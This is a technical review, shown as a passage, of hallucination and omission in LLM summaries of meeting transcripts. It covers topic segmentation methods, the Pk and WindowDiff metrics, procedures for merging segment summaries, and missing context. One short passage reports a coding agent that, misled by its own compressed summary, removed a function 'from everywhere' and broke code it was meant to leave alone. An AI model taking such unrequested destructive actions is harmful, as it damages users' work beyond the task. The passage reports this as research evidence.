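Belem and colleagues combined two to ten conversations of about 750 words each and asked five models, including GPT-4o, to list points about one subtopic. An LLM judge compared each point with a reference list for that subtopic. Any point that matched nothing on the list counted as a hallucination, even if a conversation supported it. Suppose someone asks for points about the cost of the school's roof and the model adds, correctly, that Lena will ring the builder. Belem and colleagues would count that point as a hallucination, but it would be a supported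 fact under OmniCSEval.

The researchers also read more than 700 of the points. They published a breakdown of the errors for news articles, in which fabrications made up at most 9% of each model's errors and subtly misrepresented details made up between 9% and 37%. Most errors were points that were too general to be informative or that ignored the instructions. If the errors in the conversation summaries were similar, the headline rates largely measure relevance. The researchers counted partial matches as correct, and they note that the choice of scoring rule shifts the results for conversations by about 30%.

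Their experiment comes close to testing the effect of length on conversational material. Going from two conversations to ten increases the input from about 1,500 words to 7,500. The hallucination rate changed by no more than about five percentage points for most models and by up to ten for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the summaries covered a much smaller share of the reference points. This matches OmniCSEval, where long conversations mainly led to omissions. However, the ten conversations were separate, so the experiment does not show what happens in one long meeting where people return to earlier decisions and change them.

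In another test, the researchers asked about subtopics that none of the conversations or articles discussed, and told the models to say so if they found nothing. GPT-3.5-Turbo still wrote a summary about 79% of the time and GPT-4o about 44%. The same error could occur when someone segments a meeting and asks for the decisions in each segment, because many segments will not contain one.

### Neglect of the middle, and the effect of length

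The usual argument for segmenting is that models make poor use of material in the middle of a long input. Wan and colleagues tested whether this affects the faithfulness of summaries, using six collections of mostly news and scientific texts. One collection, SummHay, includes short artificial conversations, but none contains transcripts of real meetings. Each input consisted of several documents or several sections of one article. The researchers matched each summary sentence to the document or section that best supported it, so that they could compare the faithfulness of sentences about the beginning, middle and end of the input.

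On four of the six collections, summaries were generally less faithful to the middle of the input than to its beginning or end. The models included GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Wan and colleagues then reordered the documents to put the most important ones first, in the middle or last. If models neglect the middle, faithfulness should be lowest when the important documents are there. The scores below are for GPT-4o.

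| Collection | Original order | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |
| PubMed (medical articles) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Other scientific articles | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

Only MultiNews and MultiXScience fit the prediction. On both sets of scientific articles, the middle was the best place for the important sections, but those two results are harder to interpret because moving an article's sections also disrupts its argument. On SummHay, whose inputs are far longer (100 documents and about 88,000 words), the summaries were least faithful when the important documents came first. There is therefore better evidence that position matters than that the middle is always the weak point.

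Wan and colleagues also added documents one at a time and scored a new summary after each addition. On the scientific articles, faithfulness fell as the input grew and then rose again past a certain length. They suggest that the models had begun to concentrate on the later documents. On MultiNews, faithfulness rose steadily for most models. The longest of these inputs averaged under 8,000 words, so the turning points came at lengths that many meetings exceed. A shorter input can therefore produce a more or less faithful summary than a longer one, depending on the material and the two lengths. Segmenting did not solve the problem, because merging separate summaries lowered faithfulness in their tests.

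There is also some evidence from conversations alone, though it concerns omissions. In the study by Ramnath and colleagues, the whole turns that Llama-3.3-70B left out usually came from the middle of the chat. This is partly because the annotators ignored greetings, which open many chats. But the chats had at most 20 turns, so a model can omit the middle of even a very short input. Segmenting a meeting may therefore not prevent these omissions, since each segment also has a middle.

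### Errors late in long summaries

A different explanation is the length of the output. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in up to about 30% of the article's length. They split each summary into atomic facts, scored the facts against the article and compared the scores across five equal parts of the summary.

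For three of the models, faithfulness was usually lowest at the end of the summary. With 8,000-token articles, Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. The exception was Mistral-7B, whose final fifth was often at least as good as the rest. Human-written summaries of news articles did not show this decline, so it is not simply a feature of summaries.

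Yang and colleagues think that attention may explain the difference. As the summary grew, most of the models' attention shifted away from the source and toward the text they had already written, while Mistral's stayed about even. This is a correlation across a handful of models, but it suggests how one unsupported sentence could lead to another.

The researchers also asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words from the same range of articles. The decline towards the end was smaller, and about the same for 1,000-token and 8,000-token articles. In this experiment, the length of the summary mattered more than the length of the source.

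Segmenting can shorten each piece of text the model writes, and this helped when Yang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B summarise 7,000-token articles in chunks and merge the results. The gap in score between the last fifth and the average of the other four shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0, and the average score across all five parts rose from about 0.72 to 0.77. This is direct evidence for segmenting, but it comes from one small model and one kind of text, and the study did not test dialogues or meeting transcripts.

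*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, also found that a GPT-5.1 judge gave longer answers lower faithfulness scores. The correlation was clear on one set of questions (−0.56) but weak on two others (about −0.25), where it could have been due to chance.

In summaries of conversations, errors are concentrated near the end, even when the summary is short. In the lists that Belem and colleagues collected, later points were less accurate than earlier ones, apart from some vague opening remarks. In the chats that Ramnath and colleagues studied, invented statements and explanations from outside the chat occurred mostly at the end of the summary, often because the model finished with a comment of its own. Segmenting would not necessarily prevent this, because the model may add such a comment to the end of each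 segment's summary.

### Pronouns, interruptions and returning topics

A model has to work out what a phrase such as "that one" refers to and how separate remarks connect. If two people interrupt each other, the answer to a question may come several turns later, after an answer to something else. A group may also settle a point, move on, and change its mind half an hour later.

The studies of error types show that models get such links wrong. In the LLM summaries that Ramprasad and colleagues examined, 42% of reference errors were failures to identify what a pronoun or noun stood for. Ramnath and colleagues found summaries that attached a correct detail to the wrong item, such as a television programme to the wrong streaming service. However, none of these researchers varied the number of pronouns, interruptions or returning topics while keeping everything else the same. These features plausibly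 cause hallucinations, but nobody has measured how many.

Segmenting is most likely to do harm when a cut separates a reference, such as Tom's "I will do it", from the remark that explains it. In a single pass, that remark is in the model's input, though the model doesn't always use it. Cutting where the subject changes should avoid most of these cases, because the explanation is usually close by.

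Careful segmentation helps less when a topic returns later in the conversation. Suppose a school's governors agree on a builder at the start of a meeting and reject the same builder at the end. A model that summarises only the first segment will report the agreement, which is accurate for that segment. The mistake becomes visible only when someone compares that summary with the summary of the last segment. A model that summarises the whole transcript at once can make the same mistake, but it has the information to avoid it.

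### Speech recognition errors

Most automatic transcripts contain wrong words. Researchers usually measure these errors with the word error rate, which is the number of inserted, missing and substituted words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) tested how many errors a transcript can contain before summaries get worse. They turned 35 QMSum transcripts into synthetic speech, added echo and increasing amounts of office noise, and transcribed the results with Whisper, a speech recognition model. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, then summarised the transcripts.

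The summaries did not become significantly worse until the word error rate reached about 0.2, or one word in five, though the threshold varied from 0.07 to 0.3 between models. Shapira and colleagues also corrected one type of word at a time. For three of the four models, correcting names improved the summaries most per word changed.

These results are about overall quality. GPT-4o-mini chose the better summary in each pair, and the researchers also calculated ROUGE, but they did not count unsupported statements. A judge comparing overall quality could easily prefer a fluent summary that contains a wrong name. The synthetic speech also began as clean audio without overlapping speech, a common source of trouble in real meetings.

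*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions in transcribing conversations, argues that an LLM can correct or compensate for some wrong words and speaker labels as it summarises. This makes hallucinations harder to count. If Priya says "four thousand" and the software transcribes it as "fourteen thousand", a summary that repeats £14,000 matches the transcript but misreports the meeting. If the LLM instead infers the correct figure from a later remark, a judge checking the summary against the transcript may flag that figure as unsupported.

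Splitting the transcript into segments does not correct transcription errors, and it could make them harder to repair. The software may garble a name in one place and get it right in another, but the model can use the correct version only if both are in the same segment.

### Heavy compression

A summary of a long meeting has to leave out nearly everything, and LLMs tend to leave out a larger share of longer transcripts because their summaries stay about the same length. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), a study of how AI agents condense their own working history, found that neither a longer input nor a request for a longer summary changed the output length much. The paper's explanation is that models learn a typical summary length from examples in their training data. That length is about 500 tokens, or about 0.5% of a 96,000-token input.

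A 500-token summary would be about 5% of the length of an average OmniCSEval meeting transcript. If the model instead wrote 500 tokens about each of five segments, the summaries would total nearly a quarter of the transcript's length. Having room to omit less is probably the most dependable benefit of segmenting. The benefit shrinks if a final step condenses the five summaries into 500 tokens. It may also be smaller for a model such as GPT-5, which included 80.7% of the key facts in a single pass.

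Compression can also turn a true statement into a false one. Ramprasad and colleagues found sentences that were wrong only because they left out an important detail, and Belem and colleagues found individual opinions presented as general claims. In the school meeting, "Lena will ring the builder on Monday to arrange the repair" leaves out the condition about the governors, so a reader might think the repair has been agreed.

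Even so, there is little evidence that heavier compression raises the overall hallucination rate. GLM-4-9B-Chat left out about four-fifths of the key facts in meetings, yet its summaries were 96.9% faithful, and the evidence on output length suggests that shorter texts are, if anything, less prone to hallucination. Segmenting may therefore reduce omissions but add hallucinations, since a longer joined summary can contain more false statements even at a lower hallucination rate.

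### Which of these problems segmenting could solve

The right-hand column gives the effect expected under each explanation. Of the studies above, only those by Wan and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues compared segmented summaries with single-pass ones, and both did so on articles.

| Proposed cause | Evidence | Expected effect of segmenting |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of the middle of the input | Mixed on articles and other documents; in short chats, models often skip middle turns | May help, but each segment also has a middle |
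| Length of the input in itself | Faithfulness falls and rises on articles; hallucination rates change little on combined conversations | Little or nothing, if the meeting fits in the context window |
| Errors late in long summaries | Found in three of four models on articles | Helps if each segment's summary is short |
| Closing comments, and answers about things that nobody discussed | Found in chats and combined conversations | Makes it worse, because the model writes more endings and answers more prompts |
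| Plausible guesses | Common in summaries of short chats | Nothing, or worse if a cut removes the relevant context |
| Pronouns, interruptions and confused speakers | Errors are common, but nobody has isolated the cause | Makes it worse if a cut separates connected remarks; otherwise nothing |
| Returning topics and later corrections | No direct test | Makes it worse, unless the joining step catches the conflict |
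| Speech recognition errors | Overall quality falls above a word error rate of about 0.2; effect on faithfulness unknown | Nothing, or slightly worse |
| Heavy compression | Strong evidence for omissions, weak for hallucinations | Reduces omissions, but a longer summary can contain more false statements |

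## Where to cut the transcript

Developers can cut a transcript by word count, speaker, agenda item or change of subject. The methods later in this list take more work, and any of the four can separate remarks that belong together.

### Cuts by length

Fixed-length windows are the simplest option. They need no speaker labels or extra model, and the builder knows in advance how many segments there will be. But a window can end anywhere, even mid-sentence. In an early test for *Hierarchical Summarization for Longform Spoken Dialog*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut podcasts and interviews into 60-word pieces, the input limit of one of their models. Their recordings averaged 5,622 words, or about 94 pieces each. Longer windows mean fewer cuts, but each cut is just as likely to interrupt a sentence. *Action-Item-Driven Summarization of Long Meeting Transcripts* reports that BART's summaries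 often got points wrong or repeated them when a cut fell partway through a speaker's idea.

A common fix is to overlap the windows, so that each begins with the end of the previous one. An average ICSI transcript of 10,189 words takes five windows of 2,500 words. Overlapping them by 500 words adds about 2,000 words to the total input, or about a fifth. Even a short overlap should keep most references to nearby remarks in the same window as those remarks, since Cohen and colleagues found that little of an action item's context lay more than a few sentences back.

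When windows overlap, the model summarises some passages twice, and the two versions may conflict. Suppose the first window ends just after Tom offers to ring the builder, and the second contains both his offer and Lena's reply that she will do it. According to the first summary, Tom will make the call, but according to the second, Lena will. Whoever joins the summaries has to notice that both are about the same call.

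### Cuts at speaker turns and agenda items

The next option is to add whole turns to a segment until the next one would exceed the limit. This takes little work if the transcript has speaker labels, and it avoids mid-sentence cuts unless a single turn is longer than the limit. It can still separate a question from its answer. Speaker changes are also an imperfect guide to topic changes, because a chair may close one subject and open another in the same turn. After a pilot showed that requiring topics to begin at a speaker change was unnatural, Gruenstein, Niekrasz and Purver dropped that rule from *Meeting Structure Annotation*, their 2005 study of how people divide meetings.

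If the meeting has an agenda, an obvious place to cut is between its items. Someone has to supply the agenda and find where the discussion of each item starts. Finding the start is easy when a clerk announces the item and harder when people drift from one item to the next. A long item may need further cuts. People also return to earlier items during later ones, so a segment may not contain everything said about its item. Many meetings, including most of those in the ICSI collection, have no agenda.

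### How a program finds topic changes

Topic segmentation looks for boundaries in the conversation itself. The classic method is TextTiling, which Marti Hearst developed in the 1990s for articles. It assumes that people use different words when they change the subject.

The program first drops very common words, reduces the rest to their roots and divides the text into short strips of equal length. At each gap between strips, it compares a block of several strips before the gap with an equally long block after it:

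$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2 \times \sum_t b_t^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in the block before the gap, and $b_t$ is the number in the block after it. If the first block has "roof" twice and "builder" once, and the second has "roof" once and "cake" twice, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. Blocks with no words in common score 0.

The program then smooths these scores and looks for dips. The depth of a dip is the drop from the nearest peak on its left plus the drop from the nearest peak on its right. If similarity falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and recovers to 0.5, the depth is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The program cuts at dips deeper than a threshold, which depends on the average depth in that text and how much the depths vary. Using depth instead of raw similarity helps avoid too many cuts in texts whose varied vocabulary keeps similarity low throughout.

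*Discourse Segmentation of Multi-Party Conversation* (Galley, McKeown and colleagues, 2003) adapted this approach to meetings. The program tracks each word from its first use to its last, starting again if the word disappears for a long stretch (11 sentences worked best). It gives more weight to words that occur often within a short span. A word that recurs throughout the meeting gets no weight, because it doesn't help locate where one topic ends.

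They then added signs that articles don't have: opening cue phrases such as "okay" and "anyway", silences between speakers, overlapping speech, and sudden changes in who is doing most of the talking. No single sign is reliable. "Okay" was about three times as likely as other words to occur near a topic boundary, but only 64 of its 804 uses did so. They therefore used a learning program to derive rules that combine the signs, such as cutting where word similarity is low, someone has just used a cue phrase and few people are talking at once. Someone with only a plain transcript can't use all of these rules, because measuring silences and overlaps requires timings from the recording.

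Later programs replaced word counts with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that "builder" and "contractor" count as similar. One method in *Action-Item-Driven Summarization of Long Meeting Transcripts* compares each turn's embedding with the previous turn's and starts a new segment if the similarity is zero or below. This produced false cuts whenever somebody said "Ummm" or made a passing joke. Comparing each turn with the whole current segment reduced the problem, since one stray remark hardly changes the embedding of a long passage. The program still needed a length limit, because a conversation can exceed BART's 1,024-token maximum without a clear break.

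### Asking an LLM for the boundaries

The newest approach is to number the turns and ask an LLM where the topics change. *On Memory Construction and Retrieval for Personalized Conversational Agents* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4 return the first and last turn of each segment, with every segment starting right after the previous one ends. It uses chats between a user and an assistant, which are more orderly than meetings.

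An LLM may choose different boundaries each time it segments the same transcript. *CIG* (2026), a study of group discussions, runs its segmenter five times and combines the results by voting. Each proposed cut gets one vote, and the positions on either side get half a vote each. If three runs start a segment at utterance 41 and two at utterance 42, position 41 gets four votes and position 42 gets three and a half. Without the half votes, a boundary that every run detected could look doubtful because the runs placed it at slightly different positions. Voting makes the cuts more stable, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all five runs make.

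In *Zero-Shot Cue-Grounded Topic Segmentation of Spoken Documents*, Choi, Jeon and Kang (2026) prompt the model to quote, as evidence, each phrase that opens a new topic, such as "Next, let's discuss staffing", and give its sentence number. Those sentences become the boundaries. If the model finds too few reliable phrases, they use a second prompt to have it divide the transcript by content, using a rough number of segments estimated in the first step. Depending on the model, 80% to 93% of the documents needed only the first step.

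Using an LLM to find the cuts costs about two US cents per document with the two commercial models tested. But the model has to read the entire transcript to find them, so if the same model is going to write the summary, it could do so in a single pass.

### Measuring a misplaced cut

The usual error measure is Pk. To calculate it, a program takes every pair of utterances that are k apart and checks whether they fall in the same segment, both in the reference segmentation and in the one being tested. Pk is the share of pairs on which the two segmentations disagree, so 0 is perfect. The value of k is half the average length of the reference segments.

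Suppose a transcript has twelve utterances. The first six are about the roof and the last six are about the summer fair. The average segment has six utterances, so k is 3 and there are nine pairs. A program cuts after utterance 7, one too late.

| Pairs | Reference | Program | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6 | Same segment | Same segment | 0 |
| 4 and 7 | Different | Same segment | 1 |
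| 5 and 8, 6 and 9 | Different | Different | 0 |
| 7 and 10 | Same segment | Different | 1 |
| 8 and 11, 9 and 12 | Same segment | Same segment | 0 |

Two of the nine pairs disagree, so Pk is 0.22. Making no cut would give 3/9, or 0.33. Cutting two utterances late would give 4/9, or 0.44, which is worse than not cutting.

Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, found several faults in Pk. It usually penalises a missed boundary more than a false one, and it can overlook an extra cut close to a real boundary. They proposed WindowDiff, which compares the number of cuts between the two utterances in each pair:

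$$\text{WindowDiff} = \frac{\text{pairs with a different number of cuts between them}}{N - k}$$

N is the number of utterances, so the denominator is again nine. WindowDiff is also 0.22 for the single late cut. If the program instead cuts in the right place and then again one utterance later, Pk is only 0.11, but WindowDiff is 0.33. *Unbiased discourse segmentation evaluation* (Niekrasz and Moore, 2010) showed that both Pk and WindowDiff favour segmentations with few cuts or with cuts next to each other.

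Neither measure accounts for what a cut separates, so a cut between a question and its answer could get the same score as a harmless cut between two remarks about the weather.

### How well the methods do

Choi and colleagues report the best recent scores on meetings. The table gives Pk, and the two LLM rows are averages over six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. None of the methods was trained on labelled meetings.

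| Method | AMI | ICSI | MeetingBank | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTiling | 0.611 | 0.716 | 0.648 | 0.630 |
| Embeddings (BERT) | 0.420 | 0.473 | 0.420 | 0.407 |
| LLM groups sentences by topic | 0.309 | 0.333 | 0.206 | 0.416 |
| LLM quotes topic openings | 0.216 | 0.212 | 0.069 | 0.301 |

The QMSum column covers only 20 parliamentary committee meetings, and the MeetingBank column 28 council meetings. The error on council meetings is very low, probably because officials formally introduce each item.

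Across all six collections that Choi and colleagues used, which also include YouTube videos, even the best method found only about 56 of every 100 true boundaries to within two sentences and added 58 false ones, so roughly half of its cuts were wrong by that standard. TextTiling found slightly more true boundaries, about 62, but added more than 1,300 false ones. It detects changes of vocabulary over short stretches, whereas a typical ICSI topic lasts 241 sentences.

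Galley and colleagues' 2003 program had a Pk of 0.23 on 25 ICSI meetings, compared with 0.32 when it used only word repetition. The 0.23 is close to the best 2026 figure for ICSI, although the two tests used different sets of meetings and the older program learned its rules from other meetings in the same collection. Silences and changes of speaker evidently carry a lot of information about topics.

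Scores also depend on how finely the reference divides the meeting. The reference in Li and Chu's *Rethinking Meeting Effectiveness* (2026) divides AMI meetings into an average of 18.9 short segments. The best LLM they tested, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, reached a Pk of 0.33, against 0.42 for making no cuts. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 28.7 segments per meeting. Its Pk of 0.36 beat making no cuts, but its WindowDiff of 0.45 did not, because WindowDiff counts the extra cuts. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the reference boundaries, using the original human annotations as a guide, so these scores partly measure agreement between models.

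### How far people agree

A low error score means little if people can't agree on the right answer. Gruenstein and colleagues had two students divide 65 meetings, mostly from ICSI, in whatever way would best help someone who had missed them. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

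The two students' average kappa on the main topics was 0.41, even after they had discussed their early disagreements. Kappa gives no credit for near misses, because both students must mark a boundary in the same 20-second interval. Pk, which does give credit for near misses, averaged 0.28 between them.

Galley and colleagues had at least three people divide each of their 25 meetings by topic, and agreement was significantly better than chance in 19 of them. Beating chance is easy here, because a typical meeting had about 770 places where a topic could change and the majority chose only enough for 7.5 segments. Agreement was higher on AMI, where the participants follow a set agenda. In *Automatic Topic Segmentation and Labeling in Multiparty Dialogue*, Hsueh and Moore report a kappa of 0.66 for main topics and 0.59 for subtopics, but only two meetings had more than one annotator.

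People also disagree about how many topics a meeting contains. Hsueh and Moore count eight main segments in an average AMI meeting, fewer than half as many as in Li and Chu's version. Both counts can be reasonable, because a discussion of a product's design contains shorter discussions of its colour, buttons and battery.

The best 2026 method's Pk on ICSI is 0.21, lower than the 0.28 between the two students. This suggests that a further small drop in Pk could just mean a closer match to one annotator's preferences. It doesn't prove that the LLMs are better than people at finding topics, because the annotations and time units differ. Someone building a summariser may do better to choose the segment size first. *Action-Item-Driven Summarization of Long Meeting Transcripts* kept segments large, ignoring small topic changes, so that the summariser would have enough context.

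### Conversations that no cut can divide cleanly

All these methods divide the transcript into consecutive stretches, which assumes that people finish one topic before starting the next, but sometimes two conversations overlap. Priya and the bursar may go on discussing the roof while Tom and Lena try to get the projector working, so remarks from the two conversations alternate in the transcript. A cut anywhere in that passage splits both conversations. If the passage is left whole, the summariser gets both conversations mixed together, and "it's still not working" could refer to the projector or the roof.

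A topic may also return an hour later. The annotators who worked for Gruenstein and colleagues gave the later discussion the same name as the earlier one, which suggests a remedy: collect all the passages with the same name and summarise them together. That works only if the names are right and everything relevant appears under them. A group can easily change a decision while discussing something else, as in this invented meeting:

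| Segment | What the transcript contains | Summary of that segment alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open day | Priya suggests holding the open day on 14 May. Tom and Lena agree. | The open day will be on 14 May. |
| Roof | Lena reports that the builder can start in June. | The builder can start in June. |
| Catering, an hour later | Tom reports that the caterer has no staff free that day. Priya answers, "Push it back a week, then", and the others agree. | The caterer has no staff free, so the group postponed the catering by a week. |

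Joining these summaries produces the false statement that the open day will be on 14 May, when the group had moved it to 21 May. The third summary also misinterprets "it", which meant the open day. The catering segment never mentions the open day by name, so the model filled in a different referent.

Better topic segmentation would not have prevented either error. The cuts fall exactly where the subject changes, so the segmentation error would be 0 on both Pk and WindowDiff. Collecting passages by name would also not have helped, because the new date came up in the discussion of catering.

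## Summarising the segments and joining the results

Whether the wrong open-day date reaches the final summary depends partly on how the system joins the segments. If the joining model receives only the three segment summaries, it can't restore the new date because none of them contains it. If the model receives the summary so far, which gives the date as 14 May, and the transcript of the catering discussion, it could work out that "it" meant the open day. But each time a model rewrites a summary, it may drop or distort correct details.

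### Four joining procedures

In plain concatenation, a model summarises each segment in a separate call, and ordinary software puts the results in order under topic headings. No model compares the summaries, so repetitions and contradictions remain.

One way to merge the segment summaries is to give them all to a model in a single extra call and have it write one summary. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do this with a very simple prompt. They tell the model that each summary covers one part of the text, in order, and ask it to summarise the summaries into one.

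Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, define the other two procedures, which they used on books too long for the context windows of most models at the time. Hierarchical merging works as follows:

1. The model summarises each segment separately.
2. It merges as many consecutive summaries as fit in the context window. After the first group, the prompt also includes earlier merged summaries from the same level as context.
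3. It repeats the second step on the merged summaries until one is left.

Incremental updating keeps a single running summary:

1. The model summarises the first segment.
2. It receives this summary and the text of the next segment, and revises the summary to include the new information.
3. If the summary has become too long, a separate call compresses it. The model then moves on to the next segment.

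Chang and colleagues needed the compression call because the models kept adding to the running summary and rarely removed anything. In hierarchical merging, they could just ask the model to try again if a merged summary was too long.

The table compares the procedures for a transcript with eight segments. The last column counts how often a model rewrites a fact after it first enters a summary.

| Procedure | Model calls | Later rewrites of a fact |
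|---|---|---|
| Plain concatenation | 8 | 0 |
| One merge | 9 | 1 |
| Hierarchical merging, in groups of four | 11 | 2 |
| Incremental updating | 8, plus any compression | 7 for the first segment, 0 for the last, plus any compression |

A system can also write several versions at each step and search for the best combination (tree search), which multiplies the number of calls.

Chang and colleagues compared GPT-4 summaries of 100 recent books produced by hierarchical merging and by incremental updating. Annotators marked 840 confusing passages in the incrementally updated summaries and 353 in the hierarchically merged ones. However, they judged the incremental summary more detailed in 83% of direct comparisons. The annotators saw only the summaries, so these results measure coherence, not faithfulness to the books.

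### Which steps can introduce a false statement

Summarising, merging, updating and compressing all require a model to write new text, so each can drop a true statement or introduce a false one. *Slipstream* (2026), a study of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks), describes a coding agent that had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave a second one alone. The summary of its work turned this into an instruction to remove a function "from everywhere", and the agent broke the code by following it.

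Cutting off a summary when it reaches a length limit can only drop text. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a person's favourite skincare brand, through a running summary that GPT-6 Luna rewrote after every session. By session 30, the fact had drifted from the middle of the summary to near the end. In each of the next five sessions, the summary exceeded its word limit and the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end, and the fact disappeared.

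The other is deleting whole entries. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026), a judge scores each entry in an agent's summary on whether it has a source. Software then deletes the entries with low scores and leaves the rest unchanged. This can't add a false statement, but deleting a condition, such as the governors' approval in the school example, can still mislead.

Plain concatenation neither adds nor drops anything. It can still leave an outdated statement in place, as it does with the open day.

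The type of information a prompt requests also affects how much a model invents. Min and Chen analysed 667 running summaries by GPT-5.6 Luna, containing 26,881 entries. The judge found no source for 3.4% of entries recording exact identifiers, 21% of those recording decisions and 67.7% of open to-dos. These figures are upper bounds because the judge was strict and also counted entries that merely restated the user's task as having no source. They come from agents' work records, so the rates for meetings could be very different. But minutes also usually list decisions and next steps, so requesting these after every segment carries a similar risk.

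### What the model is missing when it summarises one segment

Suppose a segment begins with Priya saying, "She prefers the second option, so let's go with that." A model given only this segment can't identify "she" or the second option, because both are in an earlier segment. It also can't determine whether the group rejected the option half an hour later.

In *Don't Scroll Back*, Min and Song (2026) measured how often the earlier information is missing. They divided 35 long written conversations into windows of 1,024 tokens, or about five minutes of talk. Twenty of the conversations were social, and 15 came from simulated or real workplace-style collaboration.

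The researchers kept 900 windows in which at least one important remark depended on something said earlier. These windows had an average of 7.9 important remarks, of which 1.67, about a fifth, could not be understood without the earlier conversation. The share across all windows would be lower, because they left out windows that made sense alone.

They sorted the missing information into three types:

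- A referential gap is a missing person or thing. One speaker asks for "the other party" to send some test requests, and only an earlier message identifies the other party as the company's external partners.
- An attribute gap is a missing detail. Someone plans to reuse an earlier "distributed lock solution", but the window does not describe it. This was the most common type, at just over half of the gaps.
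- A relational gap is a missing reason or connection. Someone announces the final decision on how to select emission factors, but the decision itself is in an earlier message.

Min and Song then gave the summarising model up to 1,024 tokens of earlier material with each window, and compared ways of choosing that material. Recall is the share of gaps for which the material contained the missing information. Faithfulness is an average over three small models (Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E2B), and the ranges cover conversations of different lengths.

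| Material added to the window | Recall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.91–0.92 |
| Most recent turns | 0.41 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Running summary | 0.36 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Hierarchical summary | 0.32 | 0.71–0.73 |
| Passages similar to the window | 0.54 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Passages found by searching for each gap | 0.70 | 0.88–0.89 |

The running summary contained the missing information about a third of the time, less often than the last few minutes of conversation did. The length of the conversations probably explains much of this. In the social conversations, which averaged about 20,000 tokens, the running summary had a recall of 0.49 and the hierarchical summary 0.55. In the workplace conversations, which averaged about 81,000 tokens, their recall was 0.29 and 0.21 respectively. The meetings in OmniCSEval average about 10,000 tokens, so a running summary of a single meeting should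 lose less.

The most faithful summaries came from models given only the window. A sentence such as "the team will test it tomorrow" is faithful even if the reader doesn't know what "it" is, so missing context may often produce vagueness instead of hallucination. Also, only the prompt with earlier material included an instruction to replace vague terms with precise ones, which gave the models more opportunities for error.

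That doesn't explain why summaries did so much worse than recent turns as context, since both came with the same prompt and both lacked most of the missing information. The models may have combined condensed statements incorrectly, but Min and Song did not test this. Their judge also checked each fact against the window and the added material, not the full conversation, so it would have counted an error repeated from a running summary as supported. The true faithfulness with summaries as context could therefore be even lower. Language models also identified the gaps and scored the results, so the figures depend on their judgement.

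### Supplying the missing context

Overlapping the segments is the simplest remedy, but it helps only with references to nearby remarks. Xu and colleagues tested a 1,000-token overlap when using Llama-3.1-70B to summarise 128,000-token book texts in pieces. With the overlap, the ROUGE score rose from 0.24 to 0.25 for 16,000-token pieces but fell from 0.23 to 0.19 for 4,000-token pieces. ROUGE is a poor measure of hallucination, and books have fewer unfinished exchanges than meetings, so these results are weak evidence for or against using overlap in meeting transcripts.

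A list of participants, with their roles and pronouns, adds very little to the length of the prompt. It could help the model work out who "she" or "the treasurer" is, and might have prevented the wrong pronouns that four people in Asthana and colleagues' study found in their recaps. It can't correct a wrong speaker label, and no trial appears to have isolated its effect.

Adding the previous summary to the model's input gives it information from earlier in the conversation, but only what that summary kept. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that once a detail drops out of a running summary, it can't return unless someone mentions it again, because the model writing the next version has only the last version and the new material. The losses from successive updates therefore add up. Errors can also persist, because the model can't check them against the earlier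 transcript.

Retrieved passages avoid this problem because they come from the transcript. In Min and Song's method, a small model first lists the important remarks in a window that don't make sense alone. For each remark, it writes a search request without guessing the answer, such as one for earlier dialogue that identifies the document under review. The software searches short passages of the earlier conversation by both wording and meaning, then keeps the most relevant turns. This took about four seconds per window. Searching with the whole window instead of a separate request for each remark lowered recall from 0.70 to 0.60.

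A summary can omit information even when the right passage has been found. When Min and Song supplied exactly the evidence needed, the summaries included the missing information for only 73% to 80% of gaps, depending on the type of gap. Source passages can also help when summaries are merged. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) attaches them to the summaries at that stage.

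Min and Song designed their method for conversations still in progress, so it searches only earlier remarks. With a finished recording, the search could also cover later ones. But finding a later change of plan would require a different kind of request. "The open day will be on 14 May" makes sense on its own, so a model looking for missing information would find nothing to search for. The system would have to take each decision and search for any later remark that might change it.

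### A simple error model

A short calculation shows how errors from summarising and joining might add up. Let e be the share of facts in the segment summaries that are false. Suppose that each later rewrite turns a true fact into a false one with probability m, and that every fact goes through L rewrites. The share of false facts in the final summary is then:

$$1 - (1 - e)(1 - m)^L$$

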